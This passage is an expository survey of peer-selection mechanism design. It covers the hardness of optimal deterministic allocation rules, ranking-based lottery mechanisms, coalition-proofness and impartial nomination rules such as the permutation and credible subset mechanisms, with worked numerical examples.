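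The proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, which is to find the largest stable set in an arbitrary graph. Agent 1's possible types are the edges of that graph, and the possible types of agents 2 and 3 are its vertices. Each vertex v becomes the commitment "agent 1 wins if agents 2 and 3 both report v". Each edge e between two vertices v and w becomes a chain of four commitments, in which each clashes with the next:

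- agent 1 wins if agents 2 and 3 both report v
- agent 3 wins if agent 1 reports e and agent 2 reports v
- agent 2 wins if agent 1 reports e and agent 3 reports w
- agent 1 wins if agents 2 and 3 both report w

These commitments have weight 1, and all others have weight 0. If a rule includes at most one end of a chain, it can also include one of the two middle commitments, but not both. If it includes both ends, it can include neither middle commitment, so the second end adds nothing to the total. The best total is therefore the number of edges plus the size of the largest stable set, and anyone who could find the best rule quickly could also find that set quickly. A graph with 50 vertices and 200 edges turns into an allocation problem with three agents and 500,000 profiles.

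Lotteries make other design problems easier too. Conitzer and Sandholm (2014), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, study agents with arbitrary preferences over outcomes and no payments. They prove that the best deterministic mechanism is hard to find even with two agents, while linear programming finds the best randomised one. Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues (2014), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design*, find the same contrast for a seller who offers a buyer one item now and another later. When one item is auctioned to bidders with correlated valuations, the number of participants matters, as it does in peer allocation, because the best deterministic auction is easy to find for two bidders and hard for three or more (*Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors*, 2010). *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* (2010) uses linear programming and randomised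 mechanisms for the same kind of auction.

Conitzer (2026) points out in *Open problem* that a random mechanism would be unacceptable in many real applications. But a funder that rules out lotteries to keep things simple gives up some value and makes the best remaining rule harder to find.

### Computing a rule and describing it

Niemeyer and Preusser conclude from the hardness result that deterministic DIC rules have no simple description beyond the one in terms of stable sets. They reason that a simple description would lead to an efficient way to find the best rule. They call computational complexity "arguably the best available proxy" for conceptual complexity, which has no formal definition in this field.

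The premise holds in some well-known cases. In a model by Ben-Porath and colleagues, the principal can verify agents' claims at a cost. The optimal mechanism depends only on a cutoff and which agent is favoured, so the principal can find it by trying all the combinations.

A description can be informative even if it doesn't provide an efficient way to find the best rule. *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors* describes the best auction geometrically, yet finding that auction is still hard with three or more bidders. The description "a set of commitments that never clash" is also short and exact. The hardness result therefore rules out the kind of description a funder would want, one that makes the best rule easy to find, but it does not rule out every description that helps people understand these rules.

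The best rule may be hard to describe even when it is easy to compute. If every agent has two types, finding the best deterministic rule means choosing the best set of edges, no two sharing a corner, on a cube with one dimension per agent. This is a standard matching problem, which computers solve efficiently relative to the size of the cube. But mathematicians have no simple description of these sets, and have counted them only for small cubes.

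The result also concerns the worst case. The hard examples come from arbitrary graphs, and a real funder's environment may be much more regular. Niemeyer and Preusser leave open whether realistic restrictions would make the list of possible optimal rules manageable.

Extending the conclusion to rules with lotteries takes a further argument, because linear programming can find the best such rule efficiently when the number of agents is fixed. Niemeyer and Preusser give two reasons why the conclusion still applies. A complete description of optimal rules has to include the deterministic ones, since each is the only best rule in some environment. Many random extreme rules are also deterministic at some profiles, where they are just as complicated. Both reasons count against a formula that covers every environment. A principal with three agents and a known distribution doesn't need such a formula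 and can compute the best rule directly, as Conitzer and Sandholm recommend for mechanism design in general.

A stronger kind of hardness result exists for a seller with several items and a single buyer. *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design* (2012) proves that the seller's problem is intractable, even if the seller can use lotteries, when the problem's size is the length of a compact description of the buyer's possible valuations. Niemeyer and Preusser's theorem instead covers problems whose weights are listed one by one. For a hundred applicants, the length of that list is a more direct obstacle than NP-hardness.

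### Compulsory allocation and several units

Some principals cannot keep the good. An agency may find it unacceptable to withhold aid, an important task needs someone to do it, and a department that leaves money unspent may get a smaller budget next year. Niemeyer and Preusser show that the results on lotteries and hardness then apply with one more agent. Lotteries can be necessary once there are four agents and one of them has at least three types, and finding the best deterministic rule is NP-hard with four or more agents. With three agents or fewer, the principal only has to find the best jury, which is quick.

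The shift by one occurs because leaving the good unallocated is like giving it to an extra agent who reports nothing. The lottery on the ring of seven relies on this option when agent 1 reports 1, agent 2 reports 0 and agent 3 reports 1 or 2.

Compulsory allocation can also make peer information useless. If the environment is symmetric, so that swapping the agents' names changes none of the probabilities, every DIC rule that always allocates the good has the same expected payoff. The principal then does just as well by drawing a winner at random without asking anyone.

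When there are k identical units and each agent can receive at most one, a deterministic rule is a set of commitments of which no more than k apply at any profile. Finding the best such rule is NP-hard for any fixed number of agents n and units k with k ≤ n − 2, so the problem is still hard with ten grants for a hundred applicants. Unless P = NP, some extreme rules must therefore use lotteries, because if all of them were deterministic, linear programming would find the best deterministic rule efficiently.

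## Ranking-based mechanisms: a random choice among the highly ranked

Since the best possible rule is unattainable when there are many agents, Niemeyer and Preusser propose a simpler one that performs almost as well under certain conditions. In a ranking-based mechanism, every agent reports and can win the good. The mechanism draws an agent at random from those with the highest peer values, but withholds the good if the drawn agent's own report could have decided whether that agent belonged in the group.

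Before anyone reports, the principal picks a threshold p between 0 and 1, for example 0.05 for the top 5%. A plain p always means this threshold here, while $p_i$ with a subscript is still agent i's peer value. Once the reports are in, the principal takes five steps:

1. Compute each agent's peer value from the others' reports.
2. Rank the agents by peer value, breaking ties by a fixed order.
3. Draw one of the top pn places at random.
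4. Find the drawn agent's robust rank, which is the worst rank it could have under any report of its own while the others' reports stay the same.
5. Give the good to that agent if its robust rank is also within the top pn places and its peer value is not negative. Otherwise keep the good.

Ranks are divided by n, so the best agent has rank 1/n and the worst has rank 1. If $r_i(\theta)$ is agent i's rank, the robust rank is

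$$r_i^*(\theta_{-i}) = \max_{\theta_i'} r_i(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}),$$

and agent i wins with probability

$$q_i(\theta_{-i}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{pn} & \text{if } r_i^*(\theta_{-i}) \le p \text{ and } p_i(\theta_{-i}) \ge 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent usually ranks lowest when it praises its rivals. The rule therefore treats every agent as if it had praised its rivals as much as possible, so an agent gains nothing by criticizing them.

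The principal only has to check the agent it has drawn. If each agent rates two others from 1 to 5, an agent has 25 possible reports, so the check takes at most 25 rankings.

### Why honesty is safe and the good is never promised twice

The rule is DIC because neither condition for winning depends on agent i's own report. The peer value uses only the others' reports. The robust rank is a maximum over every report agent i could make, so agent i's actual report doesn't change it.

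The rule never allocates more than one good, because the agents' winning probabilities add up to at most 1. An agent's robust rank is a maximum over a set of reports that includes the actual report, so it is never better than the agent's actual rank. Every agent that passes the check is therefore among the top pn by actual rank. There are at most pn such agents, and each wins with probability 1/(pn).

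### Ten agents and three places

Suppose ten agents compete and p = 0.3, so three places count. Each agent can raise or lower any rival's peer value by up to 0.05 by changing its report. The six lowest agents have peer values of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0 and −0.10, and the four leaders are listed below.

| Agent | Peer value | Place | Worst place under any report of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1 | 2 |
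| B | 0.66 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.50 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0.47 | 4 | 4 |

C could raise D to 0.52 by praising it, and C would then drop to fourth place. So C fails the check, even if its actual report was harsh on D. A could fall behind B but would still be second, so A and B both pass, and each wins with probability 1/3. The principal keeps the good with the remaining probability of 1/3.

The principal has to keep C's third so that no agent gains from a rival's failure. If the third were divided between A and B, A would benefit whenever C failed, and A could sometimes cause that failure. For example, if D's peer value were 0.43, C would pass, because its praise could lift D only to 0.48. A could make C fail by praising D as well, which would put D at 0.48 and within C's reach.

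The choice of threshold also matters, and a lower one is not always better or worse.

| Threshold p | Agents that pass | Chance that the good is withheld | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | A, B | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | A, B | 1/3 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.58 |

With these reports, 0.2 would have been the best of the four thresholds. But the principal has to choose the threshold before seeing the reports, because otherwise agents could affect their own chances by influencing that choice. It therefore chooses the value of p that does best on average over the reports it expects.

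### Informational size

How often the principal withholds the good depends on how far agents can move themselves in the ranking. Niemeyer and Preusser call the largest such movement the informational size:

$$\delta(\theta) = \max_i \max_{\theta_i'} \bigl| r_i(\theta) - r_i(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}) \bigr|.$$

An agent ranked at p − δ or better cannot push itself below the threshold, so it passes the check. If none of these agents has a negative peer value, the principal gives the good away with probability at least

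$$\frac{\lfloor n(p - \delta) \rfloor}{np},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the example with ten agents, nobody can move by more than one place, so δ = 0.1. For p = 0.3 the formula gives 2/3, which is the actual probability. For p = 0.2 it gives only 1/2, although the principal always allocates. The formula allows for a close rival just below the threshold, and at p = 0.2 there is none.

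The same influence does much less harm when there are many agents. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, each of whom can affect the peer values of two neighbours, and p = 0.05, so the top 50 places count. An agent can lower itself by at most two places, by lifting both neighbours above it, so δ is at most 0.002. The agents in places 1 to 48 pass, and only those in places 49 and 50 may fail. As long as the top peer values are not negative, the principal withholds the good at most 4% of the time.

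Informational size can also be small when everyone reports on everyone. Suppose 1,000 agents rate each other from 1 to 5, and an agent's value to the principal is its average rating. One report can change a rival's average by at most 4/999, or about 0.004. If the averages are spread evenly between 2 and 4, each agent has only about two rivals within 0.004 on either side, so its report can again move it by only about two places.

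This argument does not hold when many candidates are nearly tied. If the top 300 averages all lie within 0.001 of each other, an agent can raise hundreds of rivals above itself by giving each of them one more point. Unless the leading agents have already given most rivals full marks, they all fail the check, and the principal keeps the good even though any of the 300 would have been about equally deserving.

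A single report can also have too much influence because of what agents are allowed to say. The robust rank takes the worst case over all possible reports, however unlikely. If an applicant can present decisive evidence that a rival's project will succeed, the check must allow for that report even if nobody makes it. The principal can reduce the waste by limiting how much any one report counts, but this means ignoring some real evidence.

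### When the rule is nearly optimal

Niemeyer and Preusser prove in Theorem 6 that, under two conditions, the best ranking-based mechanism does almost as well as the best DIC mechanism when there are many agents. They consider a sequence of environments with more and more agents. The first condition is that informational size, δ, converges to zero in probability, meaning that for any fixed d > 0, the probability that δ exceeds d goes to zero. Some sets of reports may still give an agent a lot of influence, as long as they become rare.

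The second condition, called regularity, is that many agents have peer values close to the highest. For every margin ε > 0 there must be a share η > 0 such that, with probability approaching 1 as the number of agents grows, at least a share η of all agents have peer values within ε of the highest. If ε is 0.05, for example, η might be 2%, which would mean at least 20 such agents among 1,000 and at least 200 among 10,000.

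Regularity requires many agents near the top, while small informational size requires that they not be too tightly packed. Both conditions can hold because the margin ε stays fixed as the number of agents grows, but the effect of a single report can shrink towards zero.

The proof has three steps:

- For a fixed p, the chance of allocating the good goes to 1 as δ shrinks and n grows, except where the principal would rather keep it because peer values are negative.
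- If p is no larger than η, every agent in the top pn places has a peer value within ε of the highest, so the winner is nearly as good as the best.
- The ranking-based mechanism therefore comes close to the upper bound derived earlier for every DIC mechanism, so it also comes close to the best DIC mechanism.

The same argument bounds the loss in a field of a given size. If all agents in the top pn places are within ε of the highest peer value, the principal loses at most

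$$\varepsilon + \frac{\delta}{p} + \frac{1}{pn}$$

compared with the upper bound. The last term only covers rounding. A small p keeps ε low because only the very best agents can win, but it makes δ/p large because more of the places are close to the threshold.

Suppose the 1,000 agents, each with two neighbours, have peer values of 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on. With p = 0.01, the principal is guaranteed an expected payoff of about 0.80. The guarantee rises to 0.94 with p = 0.05, then falls to 0.89 with p = 0.2, where the winner is often ranked some distance below the top.

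The theorem explains why incentives matter less when there are many agents. A DIC rule cannot use an agent's report to decide whether that agent is better than its rivals. When the report hardly affects the agent's own rank, the principal loses little by ignoring it for that decision, and can still use it to compare the others.

### One outstanding candidate, or one well-informed reporter

Regularity fails when one agent's peer value is far higher than everyone else's. Suppose one of the 1,000 agents has a peer value of 1 and the rest have 0.2. With p = 0.05, the top agent wins only 2% of the time, and the principal's expected payoff is about 0.2. Niemeyer and Preusser acknowledge that in such cases the rule still picks a highly ranked agent but may miss the exceptional value of the best one.

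If the principal knew that there would always be such an agent, it could set p = 1/1,000, so that only the top place counted. The outstanding agent would then always pass as long as its own praise could not put anyone else first. But exceptional candidates may appear only in some years. In a year without one, a one-place threshold makes the principal withhold the good whenever the leader could lift the runner-up into first place. A threshold of 50 places avoids this but gives an exceptional candidate no better odds than the other 49.

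How common such candidates are is an empirical question. Niemeyer and Preusser cite Fang and Casadevall's argument that reviewers of grant proposals can hardly tell the very best ones apart. This supports regularity, since regularity is a condition on the peer values that reports produce. But real differences in merit may be larger than the differences in peer value, and ranking candidates by peer value cannot recover differences that the reviewers did not see.

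A single reporter who knows about everyone violates the other condition, because that person can rearrange the whole ranking. The bound above is then useless, but the rule may still work well. Suppose one agent knows how good all the others are and nobody else knows anything. The others cannot affect any peer value, so their robust ranks equal their actual ranks. Only the informed agent can fail the check because of its own report, which wastes at most one of the top pn places, or 2% of the probability when pn is 50.

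Informational size exaggerates the problem here because it measures the influence of the most influential agent, even if the others have none. The waste is serious only when many of the leading agents can each move themselves a long way in the ranking. This could happen if every project used one of two competing methods and opinion was almost evenly divided on which one worked. One more report might then move every project using one method ahead of every project using the other.

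### Ranking or a jury

A jury also avoids conflicts of interest, without ever having to withhold the good. Yet Niemeyer and Preusser show that juries can fall well short of the best rule even as informational size vanishes. The earlier example with three yes-or-no observers illustrates this once we add any number of agents who know nothing and are worth 0. In each of the six possible combinations, one observer is worth 1, and the reports of the other two identify that observer.

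An observer can affect the peer values of only the other two, so δ is at most 2/n and approaches 0 as n grows. The best jury still picks the right agent only 2/3 of the time, because an observer who serves as a juror cannot win. A ranking-based mechanism with a single place picks the right agent every time, because that agent's peer value is 1 and the others' are 0, whatever the right agent reports. Regularity does not hold here, since only one agent is near the top, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient for good performance but not necessary.

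Juries do well when the principal has no reason to expect particular agents to be especially informative or especially deserving. In an earlier paper, *Simple Allocation with Correlated Types*, Niemeyer and Preusser (2023) proved that juries are nearly optimal in large fields if agents are exchangeable as sources of information. The principal then loses little by ignoring the candidates' reports. The later paper adds a second condition of this kind, that agents are exchangeable as recipients, under which the principal loses little by excluding the jurors from winning.

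A jury can even beat the ranking-based mechanism. In the example of 1,000 agents with evenly spaced peer values, suppose that each agent's peer value depends only on its two neighbours' reports. If the principal makes a random half of the agents jurors, about a quarter of the 500 remaining candidates have jurors as both neighbours. The principal can therefore work out the peer values of about 125 candidates. The best of these ranks about eighth among all agents on average, so the principal's expected payoff is above 0.99. The ranking-based mechanism with p = 0.05 draws from the top 50 and guarantees only 0.94.

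The case for ranking is strongest when the principal cannot tell in advance which agents it will want as judges and which as winners. In a large and fairly uniform field, a random jury may be better.

Juries also have an advantage in anonymity. In the 2023 paper, Niemeyer and Preusser prove that a DIC rule that always allocates the good cannot depend on any reports if an agent's chance of winning never changes when the others swap reports. A weaker requirement covers only swaps among those whose reports affect the agent's chance. Juries are the only deterministic rules that meet it. A principal who wants to count votes without knowing who cast them therefore has few alternatives to a jury.

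### Several units, and goods that someone must receive

Niemeyer and Preusser extend the approach to several identical units. With k units and a threshold that covers at least k places, the principal can draw k of those places and give a unit to every drawn agent who passes the check. An agent who passes wins with probability k/(pn), which the agent's own report cannot affect. If k equals the number of places, there is no lottery and every agent who passes receives a unit.

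Suppose a funder has 14 grants for 140 applicants, each applicant scores five others, and the funder ranks proposals by their average scores. An applicant can fall by at most five places. If only the top 14 places count, the funder awards at least nine grants but may have to withhold the other five. If 42 places count, at least 37 applicants pass and the funder awards at least 12.3 grants on average, though some go to proposals ranked well below fourteenth. If each applicant scored fewer proposals, fewer grants would be withheld, but the average scores would be less reliable.

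The credible subset mechanism, which Kurokawa and colleagues designed for conference peer review, also sometimes selects nobody to keep reviewers honest. Its guarantee requires many slots relative to the number of grades each reviewer gives, whereas a ranking-based mechanism can work with a single good.

If the principal cannot keep the good, Niemeyer and Preusser suggest naming one or more default agents in advance to receive it whenever the rule would withhold it. With one default agent, the principal has to ignore that agent's report, because the agent could otherwise improve its own chances by making others fail the check. In the case with 1,000 agents and 50 places, the principal loses little, since the default agent receives the good at most 4% of the time and only one agent's information is ignored. With few agents, the default agent may often receive the good regardless of its merits.

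A funder might prefer to carry unspent money over to the next call. This preserves honest reporting only if the money does not benefit the same applicants. If they can compete for it again, each gains when a rival fails the check in the current call, and so again has an incentive to misreport.

### What the rule asks of the principal

To compute peer values, the principal needs a statistical model that connects reports with merit. A wrong model gives no agent a reason to lie, because the proof that the rule is DIC works for any score that the principal computes from the other agents' reports, including a plain average. But a poor model can lead the principal to rank agents badly or withhold the good too often.

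Evaluating others also takes time and effort, which the model leaves out. Niemeyer and Preusser argue that this effort may strengthen the case for ranking, because people who can study only a few rivals have little influence on a large ranking. They add that the random draw fits existing proposals to fund science partly by lottery. But the effort may also make the reports less informative, since the rule does not reward careful reading. Niemeyer and Preusser leave a fuller analysis to future work.

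They also assume that agents care only about winning themselves. According to *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (2025), the rest of the literature on peer selection does the same. If agents wanted to help their friends, the principal would have to check the friends' ranks as well, which is feasible when each agent has only a few friends.

### Coalitions

A ranking-based mechanism protects against lies by individual agents but not against agreements between them. In the example with ten agents, C fails the check because its praise could lift D from 0.47 to 0.52. Suppose A agrees to criticise D, which lowers D to 0.42. C could then lift D only to 0.47, so C passes and wins with probability 1/3 instead of 0. Helping C leaves A's own chance at 1/3.

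No useful rule can prevent this. Niemeyer and Preusser call a rule coalition-proof if no group of agents can raise its total chance of winning by misreporting together. They show that only constant rules, which ignore all reports, are coalition-proof. A group may have just one member, so a coalition-proof rule must be DIC, and agent i's report cannot change agent i's own chance. For any pair i and j, their total chance also cannot depend on their reports, so agent i's report cannot change agent j's chance either. Since this holds for every pair, no report affects anyone's chance of winning.

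The result still holds if a coalition forms only when some members gain and none lose. It also applies to juries, where a juror can favour a candidate without giving anything up. Niemeyer and Preusser do not find the result surprising, because in their model the principal can influence agents only through the allocation itself. A gains nothing directly by helping C, so A also needs another reason to keep an agreement with C. Repeated contact could provide one if the two expect to review each other again, and Niemeyer and Preusser suggest studying collusion in a model where agents meet more than once.

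## Guarantees without a statistical model: selection by nominations

Peer values depend on a statistical model, which a funder may not have the data to build. Another body of theory needs no such model. In this theory, each agent nominates some of the others, and an agent's merit is the number of nominations it receives.

The three-candidate example showed that an impartial rule cannot always pick the leader, the agent with the most nominations. Researchers therefore ask how close a rule can come. They call a rule α-optimal if, for every possible set of ballots,

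$$E[\text{nominations of the winner}] \ge \alpha \times \text{nominations of the leader}.$$

If the most-nominated agent has 40 nominations, a 1/2-optimal rule must select a winner with at least 20 on average. This must hold for every possible set of ballots, so the principal doesn't need to know how likely each one is.

### Why rules without lotteries guarantee so little

Suppose two agents nominate each other and nobody else nominates anyone. A deterministic rule with one winner must reject at least one of them. If that agent withdraws its nomination of the other, impartiality requires that it still loses, even though it is now the only agent with a nomination. The winner has no nominations, so α is 0.

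*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) proves that α is also 0 for deterministic rules that select any fixed number k of the n agents, even if only one agent loses. Suppose α were above 0, and let Z be an agent who loses when all ballots are empty. There are $2^{n-1}$ sets of ballots in which each of the other agents either nominates Z or abstains. Whenever someone nominates Z, no one else has a nomination, so Z must be among the winners. Z therefore wins in $2^{n-1} - 1$ cases, an odd number. Any other agent wins in an even number of cases, because the cases form pairs that differ only in that agent's own ballot, and the agent wins in both or in neither. The total number of wins is therefore odd, which is a contradiction, because k winners in each of $2^{n-1}$ cases make an even total.

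Both arguments depend on empty ballots. Holzman and Moulin instead require everyone to nominate exactly one other agent. They prove that no impartial rule can then satisfy two modest conditions: negative unanimity, which means that an agent with no nominations never wins, and positive unanimity, which means that an agent whom all the others nominate always wins.

The proof first turns the rule into a lottery by averaging it over all ways of renaming the agents. The lottery is still impartial, never picks an agent who has no nominations, and treats agents in equivalent positions alike. With four agents, the proof derives the winning chances from these properties in four steps.

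| A, B, C and D nominate | Chances of winning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, A | 1/4 each | All four are in equivalent positions |
| C, C, A, A | A and C 1/2 each | B and D have no nominations, and A and C are in equivalent positions |
| B, C, A, A | A 1/2, B 1/4, C 1/4 | Only C's ballot differs from the first row and only A's from the second, so C keeps 1/4 and A keeps 1/2. D has no nominations, so B gets the rest |
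| B, A, A, A | A 3/4, B 1/4 | Only B's ballot differs from the third row, so B keeps 1/4, and A gets the rest |

In the last row, everyone else nominates A, but A wins with probability only 3/4. With n agents, this probability is (n − 1)/n. A would always win if the original rule satisfied positive unanimity.

Every deterministic rule therefore, in some case, either picks an agent with no nominations or chooses an agent with one nomination over an agent with n − 1, so its α is at most 1/(n − 1).

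Holzman and Moulin also propose a rule that fails only in unusual cases. It divides the agents into districts. An agent becomes a local winner if a majority of its district nominates it. The prize goes to the local winner with the most nominations from agents who are not local winners. If there are no local winners, the prize goes to a default agent chosen in advance, even if nobody nominated that agent. The rule ignores the default agent's ballot when determining the local winners.

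This rule depends on who cast each ballot. Holzman and Moulin prove that an impartial rule that uses only the tallies must always pick the same agent. Under such a rule, whether an agent wins can depend only on its own tally. Suppose A wins when everyone has one nomination. Then A wins whenever A has exactly one. If another agent could win with, say, five nominations, there would be ballots that give A one and that agent five, and both would have to win, which is impossible.

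### Random partition and the permutation mechanism

Lotteries do much better. Alon and colleagues propose a random partition, which works like a jury chosen by coin toss:

1. Toss a fair coin for each agent to make it a voter or a candidate.
2. Count only the nominations that voters give to candidates.
3. Give the prize to the candidate with the highest count.

The leader becomes a candidate with probability 1/2, and on average half of the leader's nominations then come from voters. The winner has at least as many nominations from voters as the leader does, so the rule is 1/4-optimal. If there is only one nomination in total, the rule does no better than this in a large group, because the nomination counts only if the nominee is a candidate and the nominator is a voter.

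No impartial rule can guarantee more than 1/2. When two agents nominate each other, one of them wins with probability at most 1/2. If that agent withdraws its nomination, its chance of winning stays the same, but it is now the only agent who has been nominated.

Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, reach this limit with the permutation mechanism, which considers the agents one at a time:

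1. Put the agents in random order. The first becomes the provisional winner, with a recorded count of 0.
2. Count the next agent's nominations from earlier agents, leaving out any from the provisional winner.
3. If this count is at least as high as the recorded one, the new agent becomes the provisional winner. Record its nominations from all earlier agents, now including the agent it has just replaced.
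4. Repeat until the end of the order. The last provisional winner gets the prize.

In the earlier three-person example, a nominates b and c, b nominates c, and c nominates a and b. Suppose the random order is a, b, c.

| Agent considered | Nominations that count | Recorded count to match | Provisional winner | New recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | – | a | 0 |
| b | 0 (a's is left out) | 0 | b | 1 |
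| c | 1 (from a; b's is left out) | 1 | c | 2 |

So c wins. Over all six orders, c wins three times, b twice and a once. The winner has 1.83 nominations on average, which is 92% of the two nominations each leader has.

The rule is impartial because it uses an agent's ballot only once that agent can no longer win. Leaving b off the ballot helped c when the principal simply counted nominations, but under this rule c still wins in three of the six orders. The only effect is that a wins one order that b would otherwise have won.

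The worst case is again a single nomination, where the nominee wins exactly when it comes after its nominator. If the leader has many nominations, the guarantee is closer to 3/4. Suppose a rival's nominations from agents earlier in the order equal a fraction s of the leader's total. The fraction of the leader's nominations that come from earlier agents is roughly proportional to how late the leader comes, so it exceeds s with probability about 1 − s, and then the leader wins. Otherwise the winner has at least a fraction s of the leader's total. The winner's expected fraction is therefore at least 1 − s + s², which is lowest at s = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) proves a guarantee close to this and introduces the slicing mechanism, whose guarantee approaches 1 as the leader's nominations increase.

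The permutation mechanism has to process the ballots one agent at a time, so whoever runs it can see who nominated whom. Fischer and Klimm also describe a version that considers k groups in turn and can pool the ballots within each group. Its guarantee is (k − 1)/2k, or 0.45 with ten groups.

### One nomination each

The guarantees improve when every agent must nominate exactly one other agent. Either every agent then receives one nomination, so any choice of winner is equally good, or the most-nominated agent has at least two. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023) prove in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* that the permutation mechanism is exactly 2/3-optimal in this single-nomination setting.

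| Leader's nominations | Guarantee of random partition | Guarantee of the permutation mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.438 | 0.727 |
| 100 | 0.480 | 0.748 |

They also construct a slightly better rule, which guarantees 2105/3147, or about 0.669. It chooses at random between the permutation mechanism and a modified version of plurality with runner-up, a rule that selects a leader and sometimes also an agent one nomination behind.

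No impartial rule can guarantee more than 76/105 (about 0.724) for groups of every size, a limit that comes from groups of seven. The proven limit is higher for larger groups, about 0.747 with 100 agents, and approaches 3/4 as the group grows. The best guarantee for large groups therefore lies between 0.669 and 3/4.

*Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* (2019) uses a different standard, the gap between the leader's nominations and the winner's. If each of n agents makes one nomination, some rules, including a deterministic one, keep this gap to the order of √n. The deterministic rule can still pick an agent with no nominations, but only when the leader has relatively few. If agents may make any number of nominations, no deterministic rule can guarantee a gap below n − 1, the largest possible.

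### Several winners

With several winners, the principal can divide the agents into groups and select some from each group, using only the opinions of agents in other groups. Alon and colleagues divide the agents at random into about $k^{1/3}$ groups for k winners. With more groups, fewer nominations are lost, but the best agents are more likely to be spread unevenly. With this number of groups, the shortfall from the best possible total is at most of the order of $1/k^{1/3}$, so it approaches zero as k grows.

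Most of this benefit disappears if the rule must also resist agreements between agents. Alon and colleagues prove that a rule under which no two agents can both gain by lying together guarantees at most k/(n − 1) of the best total. Choosing k agents at random already guarantees k/n.

**Credible subset.** Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues (2015), in *Impartial Peer Review*, consider applicants who each score m proposals, where every proposal receives m scores. Their credible subset mechanism awards up to k grants in three steps:

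1. Take the k proposals with the highest average scores.
2. Add every other applicant who would have been in the top k after giving zero to all the proposals they scored. There are at most m of these.
3. If the pool now has s members, fund k of them at random with probability s/(k + m). Otherwise fund nobody.

Every member of the pool wins with probability

$$\frac{s}{k+m} \times \frac{k}{s} = \frac{k}{k+m}.$$

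The scores an applicant gives can affect the size of the pool, s, but s cancels out. They cannot affect whether the applicant is in the pool, because the test already assumes that the applicant gives the harshest possible scores. The ranking-based mechanism of the previous section instead excludes leaders who could have dropped out by giving generous scores.

With 14 grants and five reviews each, every applicant in the pool has a 74% chance of winning a grant, so the winners' total score averages at least 74% of the top 14's total under honest scoring. With 100 grants the figure is 95%. Kurokawa and colleagues show that no impartial rule can do noticeably better in general when the field is large and k = m². They add that the principal can keep the same chances and always fund someone by varying the number of grants less drastically.

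**Exact Dollar Partition.** A rule with fixed quotas for each group does badly if most of the best agents are in the same group. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2019) uses the reports to set the quotas. Each agent divides one point among the agents it reviews, all of whom are in other groups. A group's quota is its share of all points times the number of winners. A lottery rounds each quota to a whole number without changing its average, and the highest-scoring agents in each group fill its places.

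An agent gives exactly one point to other groups, so it cannot change its own group's total or quota. In an example by Aziz and colleagues, eight agents in four groups of two compete for five places, and the quotas are 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55. Each group gets one place, and a lottery gives the fifth to the last group with a probability of about 55%. In that case, an agent with 0.84 points wins a place, while an agent in the first group with 0.97 does not. Aziz and colleagues also ran simulations, in which this rule selected good agents more reliably than the other impartial rules they tested.

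Alon and colleagues' impossibility result covers only rules that fill every place. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (2023) gives a deterministic rule that may leave some of the k places empty. For suitable combinations of k and the number of agents n, the rule guarantees k/(2n) of the best total. With up to 40 winners among 100 agents, this is 0.2, compared with 0.025 under the previous guarantee of 1/k.

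Deterministic rules can do much better if each agent evaluates only a few others. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) studies awards of different sizes that share a budget. If each agent scores at most d others and no award uses more than a fraction f of the budget, a deterministic rule can guarantee 1 − f(d + 1) of the best total. For example, if a funder's largest grant is 2% of the budget and each applicant scores four others, the guarantee is 90%. If one award uses the whole budget, the formula gives no guarantee, consistent with the impossibility results.

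These ideas are still the standard options. For cases where selectors are also candidates, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) lists partition rules, the credible subset mechanism and PeerNomination, which achieves greater accuracy by letting the number of winners vary.

### Adding a prediction

A principal without a full statistical model may still have a prediction of who will receive the most nominations, perhaps from an outside expert or a language model. In their 2025 paper on predictions, Cembrano and colleagues judge a rule by its consistency, the share of the best total it guarantees when the prediction is correct, and its robustness, the share it guarantees whatever the prediction. Always choosing the predicted agent has consistency 1 and robustness 0.

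With one winner and any number of nominations per agent, consistency and robustness cannot add up to more than 1. Suppose the prediction is agent 1, and the only nomination is agent 2's nomination of agent 1. The prediction is correct, so a rule with consistency 0.8 must choose agent 1 with probability at least 0.8. If agent 1 now nominates agent 2, agent 1's chance stays the same, which leaves agent 2 with at most 0.2. If agent 2 then withdraws its nomination of agent 1, agent 2's chance is still at most 0.2, but agent 2 is now the only nominated agent. Robustness is therefore at most 0.2.

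Cembrano and colleagues reach this limit by adjusting the permutation mechanism so that the predicted agent tends to come late in the order, where most of its nominations count. They can choose any consistency from 1/2 to 1. A lottery between the ordinary permutation mechanism and the predicted agent would give the same two guarantees, but they argue it would fail basic standards of fairness.

| Setting | Consistency | Robustness |
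|---|---|---|
| One winner, any number of nominations | 0.8, for example | 0.2 |
| One winner, one nomination each, no prediction | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One winner, one nomination each, predicted agent placed last | 1 | 1/2 |
| Up to two winners, any number of nominations | 1 | 1/2 |
| Up to k winners, k large | close to 1 | close to 0.63 |

With up to two winners, a deterministic rule already guaranteed 1/2, the most any deterministic rule can guarantee. Placing the two predicted agents at opposite ends of the order raises consistency to 1 without reducing robustness.

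A slightly wrong prediction can also be useful. If the predicted agents have 90% as many nominations as the best choice, a rule with consistency 1 still guarantees 90%.

### Nominations and value

A worst-case guarantee also holds on average, whatever the probabilities of different ballots, so the principal does not need to know them. If an agent's peer value is proportional to the number of nominations it receives, a 1/2-optimal rule therefore achieves on average at least half of the upper bound for any DIC mechanism.

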